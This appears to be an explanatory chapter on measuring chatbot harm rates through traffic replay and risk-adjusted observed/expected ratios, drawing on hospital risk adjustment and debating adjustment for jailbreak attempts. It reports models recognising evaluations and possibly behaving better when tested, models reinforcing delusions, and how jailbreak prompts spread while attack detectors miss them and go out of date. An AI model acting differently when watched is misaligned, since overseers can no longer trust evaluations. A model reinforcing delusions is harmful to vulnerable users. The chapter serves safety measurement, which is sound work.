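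An analyst can cancel some of the environment's errors by comparing two replays instead of comparing a replay with real traffic. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. On GPT-5.5's conversations, the new model produced 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies against 0.05%) and about 40% fewer harmful mental health replies. No other category changed significantly. OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of those two findings could easily be chance. The environment had improved by then, and replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself gave rates within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones for the median category. But because of these improvements, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened.

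### Difficult prompts and old public chats

Any fixed set of prompts holds the mix constant, so in that sense companies were standardising long before they began replaying traffic. But the set may look nothing like real use. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often it will cause harm. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, yet extremism in real traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. On prompts about non-violent crime, unsafe replies fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

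Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replays.

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with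 50% for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but an error of 2.44 is larger than many of the changes a company would want to detect. Sheahan and Carroll also found a serious weakness that the average doesn't show, with errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely linked to tools and multi-step tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

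WildChat's main advantage is that everyone can use the same reference mix, much as epidemiologists use a published standard population. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its conversations to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may score other OpenAI models too generously. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check does little to rule out this bias.

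### Users, tools and new uses

A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. A user may rephrase a request after a refusal or confide more after a warmer reply. People who wrote adversarial prompts in old traffic were trying to defeat the old model, and will look for different weaknesses in the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. That result is only slightly reassuring about harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a model gradually reinforcing a delusion, because in a one-reply replay the old model wrote all the earlier replies.

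Tools are harder to replay than text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send messages, and each result depends on the state of the computer at the time. The company cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. In pairs of one real and one simulated continuation, a judge model initially mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that could not tell the two apart would be wrong about 50% of the time.

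OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. A gap that large on the same tasks is very unlikely to be chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it was being tested, but a model's written reasoning may not show that it has detected a test.

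Old conversations also contain no examples of uses that a new model makes possible. If a release lets people give the model access to their email for the first time, past messages won't show what goes wrong. Rare harms are missing because the samples are too small. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

A company could include the new uses by reversing the replay and giving this month's requests to last month's model. The old model's harm rate on those requests would provide the expected harm for an O/E ratio, with no need to divide the requests into strata. But the company would have to keep the old model and its safeguards running and pay for hundreds of thousands of extra replies each time. The old model might also lack the tools that the new requests need.

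## Estimating the expected harm of each request

A company can estimate how much harm last month's system would have caused on this month's requests, even after switching that system off. To do this, it fits a *risk model*, a formula or table that gives each request's probability of a harm event under baseline performance. The sum of these probabilities is the expected harm, the E in the O/E ratio. The three-stratum table used earlier was a simple risk model that could give only three different probabilities.

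### From a patient's score to a request's probability

Heart surgeons have long used the Parsonnet score, which adds up points for risk factors known before an operation, such as age and diabetes. To turn the score into a probability of death, Steiner and colleagues applied *logistic regression* to 2,218 operations from 1992 and 1993, after which 143 patients died. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. With $p$ as the probability of death, their formula was

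$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.68 + 0.077 \times \text{score}$$

A patient who scores 0 has a 2.5% risk of dying, and one who scores 71, the highest in the data, has an 86% risk. (The paper prints the coefficient as 0.77, but only 0.077 produces these risks.)

The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the patient's coronary arteries, although both affect the risk. Steiner and colleagues defend leaving them out because assessing them depends on the surgeon's judgement, and a surgeon who overstates them, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted.

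Chatbots have no standard risk score, so a company would estimate a coefficient for each feature from its own baseline requests. Suppose someone with a free account asks for personal advice in Spanish in their 16th message of a conversation. The invented model below adds 0.20 each time the number of user messages doubles, so 16 messages add 0.80.

| Feature (invented numbers) | This request | Added to log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
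|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Ordinary task, English, business account, first message | −11.51 | |
| Task | Personal advice | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| Language | Spanish | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Account type | Free | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Conversation length | 16 user messages | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Total | | **−7.71** | **44.7** |

The probability is $1/(1+e^{7.71})$, or 0.00045. That is 45 harm events per 100,000 requests, compared with 1 per 100,000 at the starting value. Ten thousand requests like this one would add 4.5 to the expected number of harm events.

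The formula needs only 77 coefficients and a starting value to replace the 10,000 strata in the earlier example (twenty topics, fifty languages and ten kinds of user). It can also give a probability to a combination that never occurred in the baseline period. But it assumes that writing in Spanish multiplies the odds by 1.35 whatever the task.

That assumption can fail. In simulated conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that the same user intent could be fairly safe with one kind of psychological vulnerability and harmful with another. If there are enough harm events to estimate it, an analyst can allow for this with an *interaction term*, an extra coefficient for a particular combination of intent and vulnerability.

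### Only what was fixed before the model acted

A risk model should use only information that was fixed before the AI model acted. The same rule applies to risk adjustment for hospitals. A patient who arrives with kidney failure is a harder case, but kidney failure caused by poor care is evidence against the hospital. Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) state in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* that risk adjustment should cover conditions present before or at admission, but not those that develop in hospital and could be due to the care. Since 2007 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has required most hospitals to record whether the patient already had each condition on arrival.

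Failing to separate illnesses present at admission from complications that develop in hospital can hide bad hospitals. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (2006) used 648,866 Californian admissions whose records already marked which diagnoses were present at admission. Among hospitals performing bypass surgery, 40% of those rated poor when the analysis counted only illness present at admission were not rated poor when it counted every diagnosis. Counting complications raised the number of deaths expected at those hospitals, which made the actual number look less bad.

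For a chatbot, the user's language, account type and first message are fixed before the model acts, while refusals, reply length and tool use depend on what the model does. Adversarial prompts also come before the reply, but people disagree about whether a company's harm rate should be adjusted for receiving more of them.

A labelling system that reads the whole conversation may file it under self-harm even when the assistant raised the subject, so topic labels need care. Hospital diagnoses have a similar weakness because they can reflect what happened after the patient arrived. Goodacre, Wilson and colleagues' *Derivation and validation of a risk adjustment model* (2012) used diagnosis codes that clerks assigned about two months after patients arrived. For measurements such as breathing rate, however, it used the ambulance crew's readings where possible, because the hospital could not have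 influenced them.

It is less clear whether the estimate should use a user's history, which comes before the current conversation but which the same AI model may have shaped in earlier ones. *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models* tested mortality models for Medicare patients that keep earlier diagnoses separate from those present on admission. A company could similarly separate account history from the current conversation and use only history from before the current model's release.

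Breaking the rule often makes predictions more accurate. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a reply will be harmful from the model's internal state just after it produces its first token (a word or part of a word). Across five sets of test prompts, its F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 64 to 79 for one model and 72 to 83 for another. A company could use such predictions to stop a harmful reply early. But if a new version of the model complies with dangerous requests more often, the predictor will forecast more harm, so expected harm will rise along with observed harm and the O/E ratio could stay near 1.

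### Long conversations

The rule gives no clear answer from the second message onwards. By then, the earlier replies are fixed, but the model wrote them.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When they added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Length itself seems to matter, because 100 extra messages still made delusion-related replies about four percentage points more common after adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. These users were far from typical, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary traffic.

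Treating a model's earlier replies as context to adjust for can hide a rise in harm. In an invented example, 1% of a million mental health requests in the baseline period follow a reply that went along with a delusion. The harm rate is 2,000 per 100,000 for those requests and 50 per 100,000 for the rest, which makes 695 harm events. A new model goes along with delusions twice as often, so the share rises to 2% and, at the same harm rates, harm events rise to 890. A risk model that includes the earlier reply as a variable predicts 890 events, giving an O/E ratio of 1.00, while one that leaves it out predicts 695, giving a ratio of 1.28.

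Leaving it out seems right here, because the new model caused the extra harm. But if more people had arrived with delusions already formed, leaving it out would wrongly attribute the extra harm to the model. Using only the user's messages doesn't solve this problem, because the model's replies may have influenced every message after the first.

The analyst must also decide what to score. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they planned to treat themselves. Replies were unsafe 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third.

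| What the analyst scores | Unsafe share in *TAF-MED* | Treatment of harm that builds up |
|---|---|---|
| First reply only | 26.4% of first replies | Misses it |
| Every reply | 47.5% of replies | Depends on whether the risk model includes earlier replies |
| Whole conversation | 71.6% of conversations | Counts it against the system, but only once |

Scoring only the first reply follows the rule but misses most of the unsafe replies in this test. Scoring the whole conversation means predicting, from the first message, whether any later reply will be harmful. Everything the model does after that message counts as its performance. The drawbacks are that a conversation with one harm event counts the same as one with thirty, and that longer conversations have more chances to produce harm.

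*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) deals with unequal lengths using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. At each turn, it takes the conversations that are still going and have been safe so far, and finds the share that become unsafe. If $d_i$ of the $n_i$ remaining conversations become unsafe at turn $i$, the probability of staying safe through turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

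A conversation that ends after three turns counts as three turns, so the analyst does not have to guess what would have come next. But the method assumes that people who leave would have faced the same risk as those who stay, which is doubtful if people in crisis talk for longer.

For monitoring, the best compromise is probably to score every reply with two risk models, one that uses only the account and the first message and one that also uses the conversation so far. In the delusion example, the ratios would be 1.28 and 1.00, respectively. A gap like that points to a problem in how conversations develop, because the new chatbot handles each situation as well as before but riskier situations have become more common. Conversation length, which more than doubled the odds in the worked request, belongs only in the second model. If the first model included it, a chatbot that kept vulnerable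 people talking for longer would get an allowance for the added risk.

### Ranking requests and getting the total right

*Discrimination* is how well a risk model ranks cases. The usual measure is the C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For deaths after heart attacks, Triche and colleagues raised the C statistic from 0.728 to 0.774 by using records of which conditions were present on admission. Goodacre and colleagues raised it from 0.80, using only age and diagnosis, to 0.90 by adding active cancer, physiological measurements and blood tests.

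*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It matters more than ranking for the expected count. Doubling every predicted probability leaves the ranking and the C statistic unchanged, but it doubles the expected count and halves the O/E ratio.

Getting the baseline total right is not enough either. In the invented example with three strata, 10 million baseline requests produced 386 harm events. Suppose a risk model underestimates the risk of adversarial prompts by half, at 250 per 100,000 instead of 500, and overestimates the other two risks by 17%, so that the errors cancel in the baseline total. It still predicts 386 events in the baseline period and ranks the strata correctly. But when the mix becomes harder, it predicts 560 events although the true expected number is 620, so an unchanged system would appear to have become 11% worse.

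The model therefore has to be well calibrated in every part of the traffic whose share might change. Ordinary logistic regression helps because its predictions add up to the observed number of events in the data used to fit it, both overall and for each task or language that has its own coefficient. The totals may not match for combinations such as medical questions in Burmese, or for new data. Analysts should leave some baseline requests out of the fitting and use them to compare observed with expected harm by task, language and level of predicted risk. They should repeat the comparison later, since even a well-calibrated model goes out of date.

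Another common check is the *calibration slope*, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme. A slope below 1 usually means the model has *overfitted*, or learned chance patterns in the baseline data as if they were real, so its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. If riskier requests then become more common, the model will overestimate the expected harm, which may hide a real deterioration.

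Improving a risk model's discrimination may make little difference to comparisons. When Goodacre and colleagues compared nine hospitals, adjusting for risk changed their ranking markedly, but more complex risk models changed it little further. Extra variables help mainly when they capture something that varies between the hospitals or months being compared.

### Fitting a model to very few harm events

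Because harm events are rare, even very large datasets contain little information about them. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the precision of the coefficients depends on the number of events, not the number of records. At the rate OpenAI measured for self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 ChatGPT replies would contain only about 26 events.

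If a language has no harm events in the baseline data, ordinary logistic regression will push its predicted risk towards zero. *Penalised regression* prevents this by discouraging extreme coefficients. But *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that one popular version, Firth's method, overstates the average risk. In the paper's example, 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have the event, and 1 of 5 people with the risk factor do. Firth's method in effect adds half an event and half a non-event to each group, which makes the average predicted risk 11.6% higher than the observed rate.

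The chatbot model has 78 estimates and 386 harm events, so their rough approximation implies about 39 imaginary extra events. These would make expected harm 10% too high, and an unchanged system would appear to have improved. Puhr and colleagues' simplest remedy is to keep the other coefficients and re-estimate the starting value so that the predictions add up to the observed total. Ridge regression, another common method, normally avoids the problem by leaving the starting value out of the penalty.

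Analysts can also save effort by fitting the model to every harmful request and only a random sample of the harmless ones. Wang shows that this kind of sampling loses little precision, provided that the sampled harmless requests still far outnumber the harmful ones. If a company keeps one harmless request in 1,000, it must subtract 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) from the model's intercept. Otherwise, the predicted odds of harm will be 1,000 times too high for every request.

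Data scientists often skip this correction because they only want to sort cases into two groups. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of making events and non-events equally common in ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None reliably improved the ranking of patients by risk, and they generally made calibration worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that in a dataset with 70 non-events per event, discarding most of the non-events increased the average calibration error from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points, although recalibrating the finished model corrected the problem.

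Wang's method requires a label for every outcome, but for a chatbot, labelling may be the main cost. A company can instead label risky-looking requests more often and weight each labelled request by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a simple filter flags 200,000 of 10 million requests, and these contain 250 of the 386 harm events. Labelling all the flagged requests and one in 50 of the rest takes 396,000 labels and finds about 253 events, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would find about 15. The company therefore learns far more about risky requests. But it has to estimate the other 136 events from about three, each with a weight of 50, so the standard error of the total falls only from about 26% to 22%.

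Statisticians used to recommend at least ten events per coefficient, which for 77 coefficients means 770 harm events, or 20 million requests at the invented baseline rate. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, examine a newer formula designed to limit overfitting:

$$n = \frac{k}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $k$ the number of coefficients, $S$ the target calibration slope (usually 0.9), and $R^2$ a measure of how much the variables explain. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* applied this approach to problems in pregnancy. With 118 coefficients and an outcome that occurred in 7.6% of cases, it required 12,196 records, about 927 of them with the outcome.

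Under the same assumptions about predictive strength, the chatbot model would need about 4 million requests and only 155 harm events. That is two events per coefficient, so many of the 50 languages would probably have no harm events. Pavlou and colleagues tested the formula only for outcomes that occur in 10% to 50% of cases, and even in that range it gave sample sizes that were much too small when the variables were strong predictors.

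The precision of the expected count gives a more practical minimum. With simple random sampling, the standard error of a total based on $m$ events is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the total, so 155 events give an error of 8% and 400 give 5%. The same minimum applies to any part of the traffic that may grow. Finding 400 harm events among adversarial prompts would take 40 million randomly chosen requests in the invented baseline mix, but 80,000 if the company could identify the adversarial prompts first and sample from those.

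### How well the request predicts harm

The best recent figures come from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and a language model classified 3.66% of the 41,944 replies as harmful. They then tested five classifiers using AUPRC, a measure on which a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing would score about 0.04 here. Given only the prompt, four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 and the fifth scored 0.05. Given the reply as well, the five scored between 0.65 and 0.89.

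Only the prompt-only scores are relevant to expected harm. They show that the request carries information about risk, and they may understate how much, since the classifiers were trained on prompts and replies together. However, AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks requests by risk, not whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. The prompts also came largely from collections of attacks and harmful instructions, so the scores may be quite different on ordinary traffic.

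A company can't simply reuse a risk model built for a different AI model, because the prompts that lead to harmful replies vary from model to model. In the same study, 509 prompts led at least one of seven AI models to give a harmful reply, but 159 of them did so with exactly one model and only 18 with all seven. A filter that detects malicious prompts can't replace a risk model either, since about 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious but only 8.5% led to a harmful reply from any model.

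There is less evidence about users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) groups users of companion chatbots by the depression, anxiety and loneliness they had before the study. This follows the rule, but few companies hold such information, and many users would object if they did. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and disempowerment potential generally rose with vulnerability. They rated both from the same transcripts, which include Claude's replies, so some of the apparent vulnerability may result from what Claude said.

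No AI developer appears to have published a per-request risk model that it uses to monitor harm. Sharma and colleagues' work for Anthropic is perhaps the closest, but it reports how risk varies with topic and vulnerability, without giving each request a probability.

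## Whether to adjust for adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts come before the reply, so a risk model may include them. But if it does, a company that receives twice as many attacks is allowed twice as much harm from them. Whether the company deserves that allowance depends on how responsible it is for the number of attacks.

There is little public data on how common attacks are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an Anthropic filter that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Both figures include false alarms and leave out attacks on other subjects, so neither is the share of adversarial prompts. The difference between them probably reflects changes in the filter more than changes in attackers' behavior, so a company's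 estimate of how often people attack its models could change several-fold when it changes its detector.

### The case for adjusting

The adjusted rate is meant to measure the system's performance. The argument for adjusting is that developers do not choose how many people attack their products, and that attacks lead to harm far more often than ordinary requests do. If both are true, a company that does not adjust will mistake a wave of attacks for a worse model.

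In the invented example, adversarial prompts make up 0.2% of baseline requests and cause 500 harm events per 100,000 such prompts. Suppose a popular video shows people how to attack chatbots, and the share doubles to 0.4%, replacing ordinary requests. The crude rate rises by 26%, from 3.86 to 4.86 per 100,000 requests. If the company had released a new model that week, it might well withdraw the model, even though the old one would do no better on the same requests.

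### The case against

Developers have some influence over how many people attack them, because attackers go where attacks work. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones from 2023. Many of the attacks came from a website where people shared prompts and voted on whether they worked, with the most popular at the top. The paper describes how one person discovers a successful attack and many others then adopt it. The researchers inferred each prompt's daily use from its votes, so their data illustrate this process but don't measure how strongly attackers respond to success.

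Suppose a new model is slightly easier to attack, so that 600 in 100,000 adversarial prompts cause harm instead of 500. Word spreads, and the share of adversarial prompts quadruples to 0.8%. In 10 million requests, harm events rise from 386 to 765. The expected number also rises, to 685, because the risk model allows for the extra attacks, so the O/E ratio is only 1.12 although harm has almost doubled. The adjustment attributes 80 of the 379 extra harm events to performance and 299 to traffic, but the new model's weakness caused all 379. Adjusting for a model's earlier replies is the same mistake, made within one conversation instead of across many users.

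Supporters of adjustment can reply that attacks also increase for reasons unrelated to any weakness, such as publicity or a growing number of users. They can add that if attackers came because attacks had started to work, the success rate must have risen, and the adjusted rate will show it. The adjusted rate does rise in the example, but the 12% increase gives a poor idea of what happened.

Developers can also reduce the number of attacks through bans and rules about who gets access. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). Adjusting for adversarial prompts gives a company no credit for bans that work. If bans halve the number of attacks, the observed and expected harm from attacks both halve, so the stratum's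 ratio stays the same. The ratio also stays the same if the company stops banning anyone and attacks double.

However, this control is limited, since someone who loses an account can often open another. Anthropic's ban totals also include people who broke other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so they do not show how many attackers it banned. Bans can also be mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans.

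Opponents of adjustment also point out that victims are harmed whatever the cause. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a chatbot loses just as much in a month with unusually many scammers. This is a good reason to keep publishing the crude rate, but it is not a reason against calculating an adjusted rate as well.

### Poverty and hospital readmissions

American health officials have argued about a similar problem for more than a decade. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than a risk model predicts. The model did not adjust for poverty, and hospitals with many poor patients received more of the penalties. The hospitals' defenders said that a hospital cannot control whether a patient goes home to bad housing with nobody to help. Opponents of adjustment feared that it would excuse hospitals that gave poor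 patients worse care.

Both sides had some evidence. In 2016 ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, published its first report to Congress, *Social Risk Factors and Performance Under Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Programs*. The report compared patients enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, with other Medicare patients. The poorer patients had higher odds of readmission even within the same hospital, which suggests that something about their circumstances mattered. But the hospital also had a separate effect, which could reflect worse care, fewer resources or unrecorded differences between patients.

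Comparing AI companies could similarly help explain a rise in attacks. If attacks rise at every company in the same week, the cause is probably outside any one company's control. If they rise at only one company, just after a release, a new weakness is more likely.

Congress compromised by requiring CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to compare each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients in both Medicare and Medicaid, starting in fiscal year 2019 (CMS, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*). CMS sorts hospitals into five groups by that share. It used to penalise a hospital for a condition, such as pneumonia, if the hospital's ratio of predicted to expected readmissions for that condition was above 1. Now the threshold is the median ratio in the hospital's group.

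McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method*, applied both rules to the same data for 3,173 hospitals. In the fifth of hospitals with the most poor patients, the share facing a penalty fell from 91.6% to 77.6%. Among the rest, it fell only from 75.9% to 74.4%. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that annual penalties fell by as much as $436,000 per hospital. The new rule removed most of the gap in penalties between the two groups, even though the readmissions were the same in both calculations.

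Experts disagreed. A committee of the National Academies favoured adjusting for social risk, either in the performance scores used to set payments or in the payments themselves, as the American Hospital Association reported in *NASEM issues final report on accounting for social risk factors*. In ASPE's *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020), the health department, which had commissioned the committee's work, advised against adjusting outcomes such as readmissions for poverty, partly because hospitals can improve them with better discharge planning and follow-up. It wanted Medicare to publish each hospital's overall results without that adjustment, alongside separate results for poor patients and others. Medicare would abolish the peer groups only after giving hospitals that serve the poor extra money and support.

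*Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* compared 2009–2010 with 2014–2016, before peer grouping began. Readmissions after heart attacks and heart failure changed about as much at hospitals serving many poor patients as elsewhere, and readmissions after pneumonia fell slightly more. This fits ASPE's view that a single standard need not hold these hospitals back, but it doesn't show that the penalties caused the improvement or that losing the money did no harm.

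The law still requires peer grouping. About 78% of hospitals faced some penalty in the fiscal 2026 round, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. The AHA reports that CMS has dropped the Health Equity Adjustment from a separate payment programme. The adjustment gave bonus points to hospitals that did well while treating many poor patients. Keeping peer grouping and dropping the bonus points is roughly the opposite of what ASPE recommended.

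ASPE's test for when to adjust is still useful for AI. Under that test, adjustment is more appropriate when differences in outcomes come mainly from the patients than when they are mainly under the provider's control. Developers have much more control over whether an attack succeeds than over whether someone tries it, which suggests that adjusting for attempts is more appropriate than adjusting for their success.

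Hospitals should treat poor patients, and some have told ASPE that penalties without adjustment could discourage them from doing so. AI companies, by contrast, should not welcome attackers, so some pressure to keep them out is good. But people whose legitimate requests resemble attacks, such as security researchers, might unfairly lose access.

### Adjusting for attempts but not for success

The middle view is that a company should get an allowance for the number of attempts, but not for how often they succeed. If $N$ is the number of adversarial prompts this month, $q$ their success rate and $q_0$ the success rate in the baseline period, the ratio for that stratum is

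$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{N q}{N q_0} = \frac{q}{q_0}$$

The number of attempts cancels out, and any rise in the success rate counts against the system. This works only if $q_0$ stays fixed. If a company keeps updating it to match recent success rates, each deterioration will stop counting after a few months. A strict version would also rule out giving skilled attacks their own, higher expected rate, which lowered the O/E ratio from 1.13 to 1.00 in the earlier example, because on this view safeguards should keep up with better attacks.

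This seems the best of the three positions, provided that the company also publishes the number of attempts. In the example of the new model with a weakness, attempts rose 4-fold and the success rate rose 1.2-fold, so harm from attacks rose 4.8-fold. A reader with all three numbers can judge how much of the increase in attempts to blame on the company.

The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of how hard people are trying, though. At the baseline success rate, an attacker needs 200 tries on average. Suppose better safeguards raise that to 400, but every attacker keeps trying until one attempt works. Attempts double, the success rate halves and the stratum's O/E ratio falls to 0.5, while the number of harm events stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues saw a related discrepancy when they offered rewards for breaking two versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Testers found about 0.009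 serious weaknesses per 1,000 queries in both versions, but found them faster in the later one. Those rates are very uncertain because they rest on only two discoveries in one version and five in the other. Even so, a company should track successes per attacking account as well as per prompt.

### Recognising attacks

A company can count attempted attacks only if it recognises them, and it often recognises an attack only after it has worked. A failed attack can look like any other odd request that the model refused. Piet and colleagues built a detector that combines a suspicious prompt with other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. This can reveal new kinds of attack but, by design, only those that work.

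If a request's success affects whether it is counted as an attack, the adjusted rate can stay the same when safeguards become much weaker. Suppose 100 of 20,000 attempts succeed in the baseline period. Staff recognise those 100, plus 400 failed attempts that used the same prompts, so the success rate appears to be 20%. Later the safeguards weaken, and 200 of 20,000 attempts succeed. Staff now recognise the 200 successes and 800 failures. The risk model predicts 200 successes among these 1,000 attacks, so the ratio of observed to predicted successes is 1.00 even though the true success rate has doubled.

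The solution is to label each request without looking at the reply, using the same detector for both periods. But detectors go out of date. When Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and did not update it, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A missed attack counts as an ordinary request, with almost no expected harm, so the system looks worse than it is. Detectors in real use may miss more, because the study covered only single-message attacks written by people who were not trying to evade the detector. A company can reduce the problem by updating its detector and also running the new version on stored requests from the baseline period.

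False alarms cause a less obvious error by counting ordinary requests as attacks, which lowers the measured success rate. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, which kept its miss rate down to 0.3%, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. In 10 million requests with 20,000 real attacks, that would produce about 10,000 false alarms and a measured success rate of about 334 per 100,000 instead of 500. If attacks doubled, false alarms would make up a smaller share of flagged requests, and the measured rate would rise by 20% to about 401 even though no attack had become more likely to succeed.

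### Attacks that improve

Even with perfect labels, the adversarial stratum can become more dangerous as techniques improve. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough detail, so they may not be typical. Its ratings also describe how dangerous the users were, not how often Claude helped them.

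The same study suggests that adjusting for attackers' skill would be difficult. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Attackers' risk level was also not correlated with whether they used a chat window, a coding tool or the developer interface.

To find out whether better attacks explain a rise in the success rate, a company can rerun stored attacks from the baseline period on the current system. If they succeed no more often than they did then, the attackers have probably improved and going back to an older model will not help.

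### Reading the crude and adjusted rates together

In this table, the adjusted rate is the O/E ratio with an allowance for attempts but not for their success.

| | Crude rate up | Crude rate not up |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjusted rate up** | Users and others face more harm, and the system handles some requests worse than before or faces better attacks. Check recent changes and replay old attacks. | The system handles some requests worse or faces better attacks, but an easier mix has offset the effect. Fix it before the mix gets harder again. |
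| **Adjusted rate not up** | Harm has risen because riskier requests are more common. Going back to the old model is unlikely to help unless a weakness in the new one attracted the attacks. | There is no sign of a deterioration overall, although one stratum may have got worse while another improved. |

The dispute over attacks matters most in the bottom-left cell. There, a company could calculate a second O/E ratio using a risk model that leaves out whether a request is adversarial. For the new model with a weakness, that ratio would be about 1.98 instead of 1.12 if the topics people asked about had not changed. The company would then know that its verdict depends on why the attackers came.

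### Safety cases

The choice of rate also matters for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a safety case for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Google may release such a model, or use it widely inside the company, only after a governance body judges the safety case adequate.

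Suppose a safety case for the invented assistant includes the claim that it causes fewer than 5 harm events per 100,000 requests. This claim is about total harm, so its truth depends on the crude rate. It would be false under the harder mix in the first example, where the crude rate reached 6.20, even though the model performed as well as before, with an O/E ratio of 1.00.

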